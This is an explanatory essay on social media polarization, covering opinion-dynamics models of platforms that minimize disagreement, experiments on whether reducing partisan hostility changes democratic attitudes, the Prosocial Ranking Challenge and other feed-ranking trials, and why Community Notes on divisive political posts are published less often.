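Each person in the model has a private opinion that never changes and an expressed opinion that does. At every step, people move their expressed opinion to a weighted average of their own private opinion, which has a weight of 1, and the opinions their contacts are expressing, each weighted by the strength of the tie:

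expressed opinion = (private opinion + sum of tie weight × contact's expressed opinion) / (1 + sum of tie weights)

After enough steps, the expressed opinions stop changing. Polarization in this literature usually means the sum of the squared distances between each person's expressed opinion and the average. Disagreement is the sum, over all pairs of connected people, of the squared difference between their expressed opinions multiplied by the weight of their tie.

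An example with two people shows how these quantities can diverge. Their private views are +1 and −1, and a tie of weight w connects them. By symmetry, they express views z and −z. Substituting these into the formula gives z = (1 − wz)/(1 + w), so z = 1/(1 + 2w). The last column below is the sum of the squared differences between each person's private and expressed views.

| Tie weight | Expressed views | Polarization | Disagreement | Private-expressed gap |
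|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | ±0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | ±0.33 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 4 | ±0.11 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.58 |

With a tie of weight 1, polarization is 2/9 and disagreement is 4/9. If the platform cuts the tie, disagreement drops to zero because no connected pair is left to disagree, but polarization rises to 2, nine times its previous level. Someone tracking only disagreement would conclude that the platform had eliminated conflict.

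Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis (2017), in *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks*, raised this problem for systems that recommend new connections. In their example, two people hold opinion 0, a third holds opinion 1, and the system can add one tie of weight 1. If it connects the two who agree, disagreement is 0 and polarization is 0.667. Connecting one of them to the third person instead raises disagreement to 0.111 but lowers polarization to 0.222.

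They proposed to minimize the sum of the two quantities. In the two-person case the sum is 2/(1 + 2w), which falls as the tie gets stronger, so cutting the tie would raise it. They then took a network of 556 Reddit users who posted about politics, kept the total weight of all ties fixed, and let an algorithm redistribute that weight freely. The sum fell from 138.02 to 0.0022, a factor of about 60,000. For 548 Twitter users who had discussed the 2013 Delhi election, it fell from 199.84 to 30.11. The networks with the lowest sums looked more like random networks than like two camps.

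No platform could do this to real people, since it would mean replacing most of their contacts with strangers. The Reddit figure also conceals a cost, which a later paper makes explicit. Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, set out a conservation law for the model:

polarization + 2 × disagreement + private-expressed gap = a constant

The constant depends only on people's private opinions, and it is 2 in every row of the table for the two-person example. When polarization and disagreement both fall almost to zero, nearly all of the original difference has moved into the gap between what people think and what they express. The model holds private opinions fixed, so it cannot represent persuasion. In the model, depolarization means that people voice views closer to their contacts' than to their own, which in real life might be politeness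 or self-censorship.

### A platform that minimizes disagreement

Chitra and Musco studied what happens when a platform's only objective is to minimize disagreement. They assumed that users engage more with content they agree with, so they used low disagreement as a proxy for the platform's commercial interest. A well-intentioned platform trying to reduce conflict would have the same objective.

In the simulation, users and the platform take turns. Users settle on expressed opinions according to the model. To minimize disagreement, the platform then holds those opinions fixed and adjusts the tie weights, as a feed does when it shows someone more of one acquaintance and less of another. To keep the simulation realistic, the platform can change the original weights only by a limited amount, and each user's total interaction must stay the same.

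The problem arises because the platform treats opinions as fixed when it adjusts ties. In the two-person example with a tie of weight 1, the expressed views are +1/3 and −1/3, and at those views every unit of tie weight adds 4/9 to disagreement. Weakening the tie therefore reduces disagreement immediately, but this calculation ignores the tie's role in holding the two views together. Once the tie is weaker, the views drift apart and each remaining unit of tie weight adds more disagreement, which gives the platform a reason to weaken the tie again.

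Chitra and Musco ran this on the same Reddit and Twitter networks. When the platform could alter tie weights by up to half, by their measure of total change, polarization rose about 700-fold on Reddit and about 60-fold on Twitter. On Reddit, disagreement, which the platform was trying to reduce, also rose unless the permitted change was larger than about 70%.

These large multiples can still mean moderate polarization, because the simulated Reddit users began very close to consensus. The highest polarization the model allows for 556 people is 556, so 700-fold growth requires a starting level below about 0.8.

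The model does suggest that such a consensus is easily lost. Chitra and Musco considered two equal groups with completely opposed private views, in which each person has on average c ties to the other group. Polarization, as a share of its maximum, is then roughly 1/(1 + 2c)², which is the two-person result with c in place of w. It is below 1% with five cross-group ties per person and 11% with one. The number of ties inside each group makes no difference, so a platform could raise polarization a lot just by removing some of the few ties between the groups.

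They also found a remedy, which was to penalize the platform for concentrating its changes on a small number of ties. With this penalty, polarization rose by at most 4%, and disagreement was never more than 5% above its original level. In this model, then, the damage depends on optimizing a narrow target hard and without restraint on how the system reaches it.

It is unclear how far these results apply to real platforms. Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics of opinion polarization*, note that the Friedkin-Johnsen model is one of the few opinion models that researchers have validated, but only for small and medium-sized groups. Chitra and Musco estimated expressed opinions by running sentiment analysis on posts, then used the model to infer private opinions, so their data cannot test the model's assumptions. The model assumes that contact always pulls expressed views together.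 If exposure to the other side often pushes people further apart, as the evidence Ovadya cited suggests it can, cutting ties would do less harm than the simulation predicts, and strengthening them could backfire.

Real data, however, do show an incentive to cut ties between camps. Falkenberg and colleagues collected every public tweet from a 24-hour period in September 2022 and picked out the users who had engaged with politicians in nine countries. In all nine, posts that mentioned someone in the opposing camp were more toxic, as scored by automated classifiers, than posts that mentioned someone in the author's own camp. They also received fewer likes, although the difference was not statistically significant in Canada. A platform that used average toxicity as its depolarization metric could therefore improve its score by keeping the camps apart, and it would lose few likes by doing so.

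### Does less hostility protect democracy?

Many researchers worry about affective polarization because they think it leads to other harms. Iyengar and colleagues suggested that people who attack their opponents' character will be slower to accept an opposing government's decisions as legitimate. If this is right, lowering hostility should make people more committed to democratic rules. Several groups have tested this by lowering hostility in experiments and checking whether that commitment increased.

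Voelkel, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes*, tested three exercises on a total of 8,385 people. Earlier research had shown that all three reduced dislike of the other party. According to Scientific American, one exercise had people think about a friend who belonged to the other party, and another corrected exaggerated beliefs about how extreme its members were. The exercises again reduced hostility, but people who did them were no less willing to vote for an undemocratic candidate, sacrifice democratic principles for their party's benefit or support political violence.

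*Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability* (Broockman, Kalla and Westwood, 2023) covered a wider set of outcomes in five experiments with 12,341 participants. The researchers used several methods to change how people felt about the other party, enough to undo the equivalent of three decades of rising polarization. They then tested whether this made people less tolerant of norm violations, quicker to notice the failings of their own party's representatives, more open to compromise, less inclined to adopt their party's line, or more accurate about the economy. They found no evidence that the change in feeling influenced these outcomes.

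These results are strong evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which people who dislike their opponents less will immediately think more democratically. They are weaker evidence about slower or less direct effects, because a short exercise changes how someone feels for the length of a survey, while politicians and broadcasters carry on as before. If the damage comes from hostile voters rewarding candidates who attack the other side, an experiment on separate individuals would miss it.

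*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test. Researchers and practitioners submitted short treatments, such as videos and informational messages, and the study compared 25 of them in a sample of about 32,000 Americans. Nearly all reduced animosity toward the other party. Far fewer reduced support for undemocratic practices, and those were mostly not the ones that reduced animosity most. Stories about sympathetic people on the other side, or about identities the two sides share, reduced dislike most. Correcting false beliefs about what opponents think, and warning about the collapse of democracy, did more to reduce support for undemocratic practices. A correction exercise had failed in the 2022 study, so it seems to matter which false belief is corrected.

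The megastudy shows that democratic attitudes respond to treatments aimed at them, so the earlier failures don't mean these attitudes are fixed. A platform that cares about support for democratic rules could measure that support and would have little reason to use the thermometer as a substitute.

Reducing polarization may have different effects outside the United States. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous* describes an experiment in several countries in which reducing polarization made people less willing to discriminate against political opponents, more supportive of democratic principles and more open to compromise, except in the United States, where the treatment had no effect. It would be a mistake to generalize from the American null results, particularly for a company whose users mostly live elsewhere, or to expect the Bergen results in American feeds,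 where researchers have done most of the testing so far.

### Whether the effects are large enough to matter

Even a worthwhile target is of limited use if nobody can move it for long. *Why depolarization is hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined the results of existing experiments and found an average improvement of 5.4 points on the 100-point thermometer, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. American affective polarization has risen by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the average treatment reverses roughly nine years of growth, at least temporarily.

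They had serious doubts about whether such gains would last and whether anyone could deliver them to a whole population. Most of the treatments were single encounters, such as one video or one conversation. The summary of *How to reduce partisan animosity* (Grossmann, 2023), an interview with Robb Willer about the megastudy, is more optimistic and says that the effects lasted. Both could be right, because an effect can outlast the survey that produced it and still fade well before the next election.

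The paper on the feed experiment uses these doubts to argue for changing algorithms. A feed reaches people every day without asking them to complete an exercise, so an effect much smaller than 5.4 points could still be worth having if it persists. Like Ovadya, the paper also predicts that producers will adapt if a platform changes the feed for everyone, which would add to the effect. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it.

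Reducing affective polarization can also be defended without appealing to democratic attitudes. Nearly half of Republicans and a third of Democrats told interviewers in 2010 that they would be unhappy if their child married across party lines. Hostility at that level spoils friendships and families, and reducing it would be a benefit even if nobody's view of elections changed. The null results of Voelkel and of Broockman therefore do not count against this argument. Critics reply that harmony can also do harm, partly because it may weaken demands for equality, so a platform cannot treat warmer feelings as good in every setting.

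Ideological polarization is much harder to defend as a target. Parties that offer different policies give voters a choice, and a platform that worked to bring opinions together would be trying to change its users' politics. It would also have to decide where they should meet. If one group wants to end a discriminatory law and the other wants to keep it, there is no particular reason to think a midpoint between them is right. The feed researchers, like Ovadya and Thorburn, write that they do not want to eliminate conflict or enforce consensus.

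Affective polarization is the better target, but monitoring it is safer than rewarding a ranking system for reducing it. A company could choose its ranking on other grounds and regularly survey current and former users to check how the ranking affects their feelings about each side. If the gap between those feelings narrowed while warmth toward opponents fell, staff would notice and could investigate, whereas a system optimized only to narrow the gap would continue on the same course.

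## Do feeds ranked for bridging reduce polarization?

The most direct test is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, an experiment with 9,386 American social media users that Jonathan Stray and colleagues reported in March 2026. They altered feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 presidential election and saw a small drop in affective polarization. But of the five rankings they tried, the one closest to bridging had the smallest estimated effect.

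### How the experiment worked

Participants installed a Chrome extension on their desktop computers. Whenever they opened a feed, the extension sent the first batch of posts, usually about 50, to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before anything appeared on screen. The control group's posts also went through the server and came back in their original order after the same delay, so slower loading could not explain a difference between the groups.

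More than 17,000 people installed the extension. The researchers analysed the 9,386 who completed the first survey and kept the extension for at least a week. The software randomly assigned two-sevenths of participants to the control group and one-seventh to each ranking. Everyone received a survey on joining, another in the week before the election and a third shortly before the inauguration in January 2025. The researchers estimated each ranking's effect by comparing how much its users' answers had changed since the first survey with how much the control group's answers had changed.

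The experiment lasted six months, but the surveys cover a shorter period of treatment. Two rankings began on 6 September. Technical problems delayed the other three until 5 or 6 October on X and Reddit, and until 21 October on Facebook, eight days before the pre-election survey opened. By the January survey, participants had seen altered feeds for three to four months.

### Five ways to change a feed

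*Uprank Bridging* used Jigsaw's text classifiers to reorder posts and comments. It gave equal weight to six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The researchers also planned to reward nuance but dropped the nuance classifier because it mostly responded to comment length.

*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* started from the same score and subtracted penalties for insults, threats and other toxic language, and for rhetoric such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage. Both rankings moved the average item by about 30% of the length of its batch, or 15 places in a batch of 50, without adding or removing any items.

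*Diverse Approval* replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected to appeal to both parties, scoring them at least 3 out of 5 for each. The replacements came mainly from news outlets with little political slant, civil society organisations, state governors and national legislators. From mid-November the ranker also excluded posts about city and state politics, to keep to subjects of national interest.

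*Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of each feed, mostly with posts that a language model judged ideologically surprising. The model's instructions gave examples such as Texas producing more solar energy than California, or a well-known liberal expressing scepticism about immigration. When the ranker ran out of surprising posts, it used posts that a person would probably disagree with from sources they usually agreed with, or the reverse.

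*Add News* left existing posts in place and inserted stories from 95 news outlets that two rating services considered reliable. Half the stories came from moderate outlets, a quarter from the left and a quarter from the right. The ranker matched them to topics the person already saw. The inserted stories could make up at most 15% of a person's daily posts.

Of the five rankings, only *Diverse Approval* selected posts for their appeal to both sides. The two Jigsaw rankings favoured posts written in a certain way, *Challenging Stereotypes* favoured surprising posts, and *Add News* favoured posts from reliable sources.

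### A small average effect

The researchers measured affective polarization with an index that combined the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. Averaged over all five rankings, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.003 to 0.051). The thermometer gap narrowed by about 1.5 points from an average of about 40, which would undo about two and a half years of rising polarization in the United States. The change in the index is statistically significant at the conventional 5% level, but the change in the thermometer gap alone falls just short.

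People's feelings toward their own side cooled by 0.028 standard deviations, and their feelings toward the other side warmed by 0.025. Neither change was statistically significant by itself, so it is unclear from these data how much each contributed to the narrowing of the gap.

The researchers found no significant effect on empathy with the other side, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, well-being or knowledge of the news. General trust in other people rose by about 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. This fits the idea that people became slightly more open to outsiders, though the team had listed trust only as a secondary outcome.

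People's reported experience on the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. The index of experience covered whether they had felt a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively or seen something bad for the world. The statistical evidence for this decline is stronger than for the fall in polarization (p < 0.01 against p < 0.05).

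That difference matters because the researchers tested many outcomes and describe no correction for multiple testing. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one result passing the 5% threshold would be about 40%. This concern is weaker for affective polarization, because the researchers designed four of the five rankings specifically to reduce polarization.

The results do not show whether people's opinions on issues moved closer together. The trial's public registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), lists ten primary outcomes, none of which concerns policy views. The first survey recorded participants' positions on nine issues because *Challenging Stereotypes* used them to choose posts, but the published results do not report whether those positions changed.

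A feed can change people's political opinions without changing their feelings toward the other side. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) moved some users from a chronological feed to X's algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Those users' views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, but their affective polarization did not change significantly.

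### Less time on Facebook, more on X

The effect on time spent varied by platform. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Average desktop use was low, at about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and just under two on Reddit, so the increase on X was about a tenth of average use.

If a platform has already tuned its feed to hold attention, users should spend less time there when outsiders change the feed, as happened on Facebook. The result for X suggests that its feed was not optimal even for holding attention. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's announcement of the results, says the team does not know why the platforms differed.

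### Which rankings did the work?

Some of the estimates for individual rankings differ greatly from each other, which the averages don't show. In the table, an asterisk marks a result with p < 0.05. The first two columns of figures are in standard deviations and the last two are in minutes a day.

| Ranking | Affective polarization | Reported experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
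| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |

The data are too noisy to conclude that *Add News* works and *Diverse Approval* doesn't. Their estimates, the best and worst of the results, differ by 0.033 with a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the underlying effects could plausibly be the same. The 95% interval for *Diverse Approval* runs from a fall of about 0.046 to a rise of about 0.024, so it may have worked as well as *Add News* or made polarization slightly worse. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team also says that it lacked the statistical power to tell the rankings apart.

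*Diverse Approval* provides little support for bridging. Its late start is a weak explanation, because *Add News* began on the same dates and had the largest effect. Two flaws in the implementation may have done more to reduce its effect. Until 21 October, a bug stopped it from working for people who reached X through the old twitter.com address, and the ranker relied on the model's unvalidated scores.

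People spent about a sixth less time on X, even though the model had selected posts that both parties were supposed to find engaging. This suggests that something went wrong with the selection. The model may have predicted people's tastes badly. Or people may not go to X for posts that average members of both parties would welcome, many of which came from officials and middle-of-the-road news outlets.

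The two Jigsaw rankings make a more informative comparison because they differ only in whether they penalize toxic and divisive language. The estimated effect was nearly three times as large with the penalties. That difference could also be due to chance, but it may mean that removing hostility matters more than promoting compassion or curiosity. The researchers' planned combined estimate for the two rankings was −0.029, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level.

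The results for *Add News* are harder to explain. The researchers designed it to increase knowledge of public affairs. It did not measurably do so, but it had the largest estimated effect on polarization. It also gave people a worse experience. One explanation from the team is that seeing more news about the other side is depressing even when it softens people's feelings toward that side.

### What the average can establish

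Stray and colleagues planned in advance to pool the five rankings. This let them compare nearly 7,000 treated users with the control group, enough to detect an effect that would be too small to detect in most single arms. They wanted to know whether changes designed by informed researchers can reduce polarization on average, and the pooled estimate is evidence that they can, slightly.

The pooled estimate is not an estimate of each ranking's effect. A simple average of the five rankings' estimates is −0.026, almost the same as the pooled result, but the average for the three that were not significant is only −0.015. All five estimates are negative, which is encouraging, but they share one control group, so an unusual change in that group would shift them all in the same direction.

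According to the paper's abstract, "bridging content can improve some societal outcomes". This is a fair summary if bridging includes reliable news and penalties for insults, but an overstatement if it means choosing posts because opposing sides approve of them. Only one arm used that method, and its effect was close to zero.

### Who took part, and what the feeds could not reach

The team screened more than 250,000 people, and under 4% of them ended up in the sample. Beknazar-Yuzbashev had allowed for up to 12,000 responses to the final survey, but only 3,739 people answered it. Participants dropped out at similar rates in every arm, so attrition probably didn't cause the difference between the treated and control groups. But people who kept the research extension for months may respond to their feeds differently from the many who removed it within days.

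About 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic. This seems to matter less for polarization than one might expect, because the estimated reduction was similar for Democrats (0.026) and for everyone else (0.032). News knowledge, however, fell by 0.15 standard deviations among participants who were not Democrats and did not change significantly among those who were. The survey results include about two dozen subgroup comparisons, so a few striking differences will appear by chance, but a platform considering these rankings would want to check the drop in news knowledge.

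A better reason to expect larger effects on a real platform is that the experiment affected only a small part of people's social media use. The extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and combined active time on the three sites averaged about eight and a half minutes a day. A platform that changed its feed everywhere would reach its users far more often, but it might also worsen their experience more than the experiment did.

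The effect may depend on X. Among participants who had not used X in the two weeks before treatment, the estimated reduction was 0.015 and no longer statistically significant. This result is only suggestive because the smaller group gives a less precise estimate, but it means the average effect may not apply equally to all three platforms.

The researchers expect further gains from a change in authors' behaviour, which the experiment could not test, and from less polarized users sharing less divisive material. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge announcement goes further and describes the effects of an algorithmic change as permanent and potentially compounding. Two follow-up surveys within about four months cannot establish that the effects are permanent or that they compound.

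### Earlier experiments with real feeds

An experiment that changed only how much hostility people saw in their feeds supports the suspicion that hostility drives polarization. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged any post with at least four. During a three-day baseline, flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

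For the next week, an extension pushed flagged posts far down some people's feeds, cutting their exposure by 91% compared with a control group. Afterwards, they rated the other party 2.1 points warmer than the control group did. In a parallel experiment, the extension inserted extra flagged posts, which raised exposure by 23%, and participants rated the other party 2.5 points colder than their own control group did. Both intervals come close to zero, but opposite changes produced opposite effects of similar size, which is harder to attribute to chance than either result alone.

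Piccardi and colleagues also placed short surveys inside the feed. People who saw less hostility reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the difference was gone in the survey after the experiment. Time on the site, likes and reposts did not change significantly.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* compares its 1.5 points with these 2.1 points, but the 2.1 points measure only added warmth toward the other party. Its own figure is the drop in the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other, and about half of that drop seems to come from people cooling toward their own side. Stray's feeds therefore probably increased warmth toward the other party by less than a point.

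*Add News* also has a precedent. In an experiment published in 2021, Levy invited Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other side of politics. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* reports that this lowered polarization by 0.96 points on the thermometer scale, or 0.03 standard deviations. Levy's participants chose to follow the outlets, whereas Stray's software inserted the stories automatically, so the similar results are mildly reassuring.

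The experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 election found no comparable effect. The one closest to the popular idea of bursting an echo chamber, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023), reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. These users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but they did not change on any of eight attitude measures, including affective polarization and ideological extremity. Experiments in the same project that used a chronological feed, removed reshared posts or removed political advertisements also found no effect on polarization.

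The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team explains these null results much as Ovadya would, saying that Meta changed the amount of content from opponents without selecting for content that bridges. Nyhan's experiment lowered incivility without a detectable effect on polarization, which is some evidence against the theory that hostility causes polarization. However, the software targeted sources, so any fall in hostile posts was a by-product and probably much smaller than Piccardi's 91%. Even a large study could also miss an effect as small as 0.027 standard deviations.

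Gauthier and colleagues suggest another reason for caution about experiments that switch an algorithm off, which is that its influence can persist. On X, people who moved to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists and kept following them after they left it. This could explain why Meta's chronological feed left political opinions unchanged. It does not explain the null result on affective polarization, because on X even switching the algorithm on had no significant effect on affective polarization.

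A less polarizing feed can also be more enjoyable. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) summarises a study in which William Brady and colleagues gave each of 2,000 Bluesky users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by engagement, another was chronological, and the third reduced the reach of the extreme accounts that engagement ranking tends to amplify, without judging the content of any post. People enjoyed Bluesky more with the third feed than with the engagement feed.

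According to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for Social Media*, the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Users of the engagement feed also overestimated how much people in their network disliked the other party, but this does not establish that the users themselves became more hostile. The third feed was not a bridging system, because an account could keep its reach without pleasing both sides.

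### Tests by the platforms

Facebook has tried something closer to Ovadya's proposal, using diverse approval as a signal for ranking comments, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, which cites a leaked company document and a 2023 article by Thorburn and Ovadya. Stray and colleagues count leaked platform experiments among the reasons to think that better rankings could reduce polarization, but they give no sample size, outcome measure or result for the comment test. Without those details, the test is evidence that a large company took the idea seriously, but not that the idea affects polarization.

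X began a trial with ordinary posts in June 2025. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) reported that a small number of American Community Notes contributors started seeing prompts on posts whose early likes suggested appeal across viewpoints. X asked them to rate the posts and say, for example, whether a post was funny or helped unify people on a polarizing subject. X planned to use their answers to develop an open-source algorithm that finds posts liked by people with different perspectives.

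On 24 July 2025 X began labelling posts that scored well in the pilot's ratings. The label said that people from different perspectives seemed to like the post, and only pilot members could see it. X called the algorithm "very basic" in an announcement quoted in *X is changing Community Notes to show posts liked by users* (2025).

Social Media Today reported that, at the pilot's launch, X said ratings would not affect how many people saw a post, though they might later help to "spotlight" some posts. The pilot could show whether contributors with different viewpoints like the same posts, but not how ranking a feed by that agreement affects polarization, because it didn't change the order of anyone's feed.

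The next test may come on Bluesky. Members of Stray's team are building GreenEarth, an open-source system that would let people on Bluesky and related apps choose or create feeds of this kind. If users choose the feeds themselves, researchers will need to separate the effect of the ranking from differences between people who choose it and people who don't. In 2024, researchers avoided this problem by assigning users at random.

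## Which subjects go unanswered when publication requires agreement?

When a proposed note fails X's agreement test, the post is left without a correction, whereas a feed ranked for bridging always shows its users something. Most proposed notes fail, and those about elections and other divisive political subjects fail much more often than those about scams. The public data only partly explain this difference.

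### How many notes appear, and how late

Estimates of the share of notes that X publishes range from about 8% to 12%. *Needs More Ratings* gives 9% for all notes, and in its data for November 2025 to August 2026, 91,670 of 857,256 notes (10.7%) were published. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that, of the 1.9 million notes written up to March 2025, X had published 12.0%, rated 2.8% "Not Helpful" and left 85.2% undecided.

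Much of the spread in reported publication rates comes from which notes researchers count. Notes arguing that a post needs no correction make up 27% of the total, and X never displays them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti excluded these notes, along with notes that had fewer than five ratings. Excluding the no-correction notes alone would raise the 7.9% that Selvam and colleagues reported for January 2025 to at most about 11%, so the higher recent figures are weak evidence that more notes are being published.

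Estimates of the delay differ even more. *Needs More Ratings* reports that notes appear 26 hours after the post on average. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, cited another study in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that put the average at 65.7 hours. Some notes take days, which partly explains the high averages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that notes published in early 2025 appeared a median of 15 hours and 17 minutes after the post, and a median of 4 hours and 47 minutes after their own submission. Much of the delay therefore seems to come before anyone has written the note, and a faster algorithm could not shorten that part. According to research cited in *Needs More Ratings*, a post has typically had about 80% of its engagement by the time a note appears.

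Meta publishes much less data. In September 2025 it said that about 6% of proposed notes were published. A year later it announced that 1.4 million contributors had produced more than 50,000 notes and that over 200 million Americans had seen one in July. Mündges (2026) critically examined the later figures in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*. The 50,000 notes average about 100 a day over the 17 months since the launch. Meta now reports an average of 240 a day, so output has grown, but this doesn't show whether a larger share of proposed notes is published.

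Mündges compares the 50,000 notes with the 49.3 million pieces of content that carried a fact-check label on Meta's platforms in the European Union in 2025. The comparison exaggerates the difference in how many claims people checked, because Meta's software copies a fact-checker's label onto matching posts. A note covers only one post, so each copy of that post needs its own note and ratings. Labelling the copies still matters to readers, because someone who sees an unlabelled copy gets no correction.

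### Disagreement, too few ratings or a poor note

A low publication rate would do little harm if the unpublished notes were bad, but the status "Needs More Ratings" doesn't show whether they were. It covers notes that divide the two sides, notes that hardly anyone has rated, and weak notes that too few people have rejected.

The best estimate of the shortage of ratings comes from *Needs More Ratings*, as described earlier. Of the 529,847 notes that failed only on the intercept, 178,783 were short of ratings rather than approval. These are about 6% of the roughly 3 million notes in X's model. About 9% are already published, so publishing these as well would increase the number of published notes by roughly two-thirds.

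That would be a large gain, but most unpublished notes are not among the 529,847. They had already failed another requirement, such as having at least five ratings or a viewpoint factor that wasn't too far to one side. *Needs More Ratings* does not break down this much larger group by cause. Even within the 529,847, the other 351,064 notes had average ratings too low to pass, no matter how many similar ratings arrived. Their raters may have been divided or just unenthusiastic.

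Poor notes are also hard to count. The 2.8% that X rated "Not Helpful" is probably far too low an estimate, because a weak note can also never receive a final rating. Sourcing seems to matter. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, 21.3% of American notes that cited a professional fact-check were published, well above the average. But contributors may find fact-checks mostly for claims that are easy to refute, so the citation may not have caused the difference.

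The Oversight Board cites a study of misleading posts on X for which someone had proposed an accurate note. For 74% of these posts, X never showed the accurate note to users, so bad notes can't be the whole explanation for why notes go unpublished. However, the figure doesn't separate disagreement among raters from a shortage of ratings, and it isn't broken down by whether the subject was divisive.

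Many posts never reach a vote. By March 2025, ordinary users had requested notes on 1.91 million posts, but contributors had proposed notes for only 12.5% of them. Four-fifths of the posts had a single request, and many of those requests probably had little merit. But even among posts with at least five requests, only 17.1% ended up with a published note.

The design of Meta's contributor queue may make this worse. Meta puts recent and widely viewed posts first, but within the queue it also shows posts less often if its software predicts they will break its rules. The Oversight Board pointed out that these may be the posts that most need context.

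Low publication rates can also reduce the supply of notes. *Needs More Ratings* cites evidence that people whose first note was published were far more likely to write another. If political notes go unpublished more often, their writers have more reason to give up, though that evidence does not compare writers by subject.

### Why political notes fail more often

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked whether the line of disagreement that X's algorithm infers is political, including outside the United States, where X developed the algorithm. They rebuilt the model from 133 million ratings. Separately, they estimated the politics of X accounts based on the members of parliament each account followed, and used an expert survey of parties to interpret the results. Because contributors are anonymous, they compared each note's viewpoint factor with the politics of the person whose post the note was about.

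In the United States, 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a negative factor, and 94.6% of those on posts by Democratic members had a positive one. In 13 countries, the researchers used an account's position on the main political divide to predict the sign of the factor. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.73 in Israel to 0.85 in Poland.

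The algorithm therefore finds the main political divide from ratings alone, as X intended. For the same reason, it works less well on posts about that divide. In the simple case described earlier, a note that everyone on one side approves of still needs about half of the other side. If only 40% of that side will accept a correction, it stays hidden even if it is accurate.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call this under-moderation "by design". X sets the threshold and the penalties, so it decides how much divisive content will go unanswered. To measure the effect during elections, they used keywords to find election-related notes and compared them with all notes from the same period, from a month before each vote to a week after it.

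| Election | Election-related notes published | All notes published |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

X published election notes at less than half the general rate in the United States and at about a quarter below it in the other three countries. It published 5.5% of American notes about Israel and the Palestinians and 6.0% of those about domestic politics, compared with 39.0% of those about scams, fraud and impersonation. These comparisons rely on the text of the notes, which stays available even when the author deletes the post.

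Some political subjects are more likely to get published notes than others. Notes about Russia and Ukraine were published 11.7% of the time, twice the rate for notes about Israel and the Palestinians. Posts about the environment, the military or law and order were more likely to have a published note than posts about equality, political corruption or human rights. Raters can evidently agree on some corrections even when the subject is political.

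The same applies to people. Contributors proposed more than 19,000 notes on Elon Musk's posts, more than on any other account's. Among his posts that were still online and had at least one proposed note, 2.6% had a published one. The figure was 0.1% for Kamala Harris's campaign account but 33.1% for a well-known conspiracy account, perhaps because neither party's supporters feel much need to defend it. These figures are less reliable than the keyword figures because they exclude deleted posts. By the time the researchers collected the posts, users had deleted 33.4% of those with a published note, compared with 15.1% of those whose notes had not been published. An account that deletes its corrected posts will therefore look as if X rarely corrected it.

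A shortage of raters probably doesn't explain the political gap. Political posts made up 65.2% of the posts with proposed notes but drew 76.6% of the ratings, which is about 75% more ratings per post than other subjects. Contributors may write more notes on each political post, so the advantage per note could be smaller.

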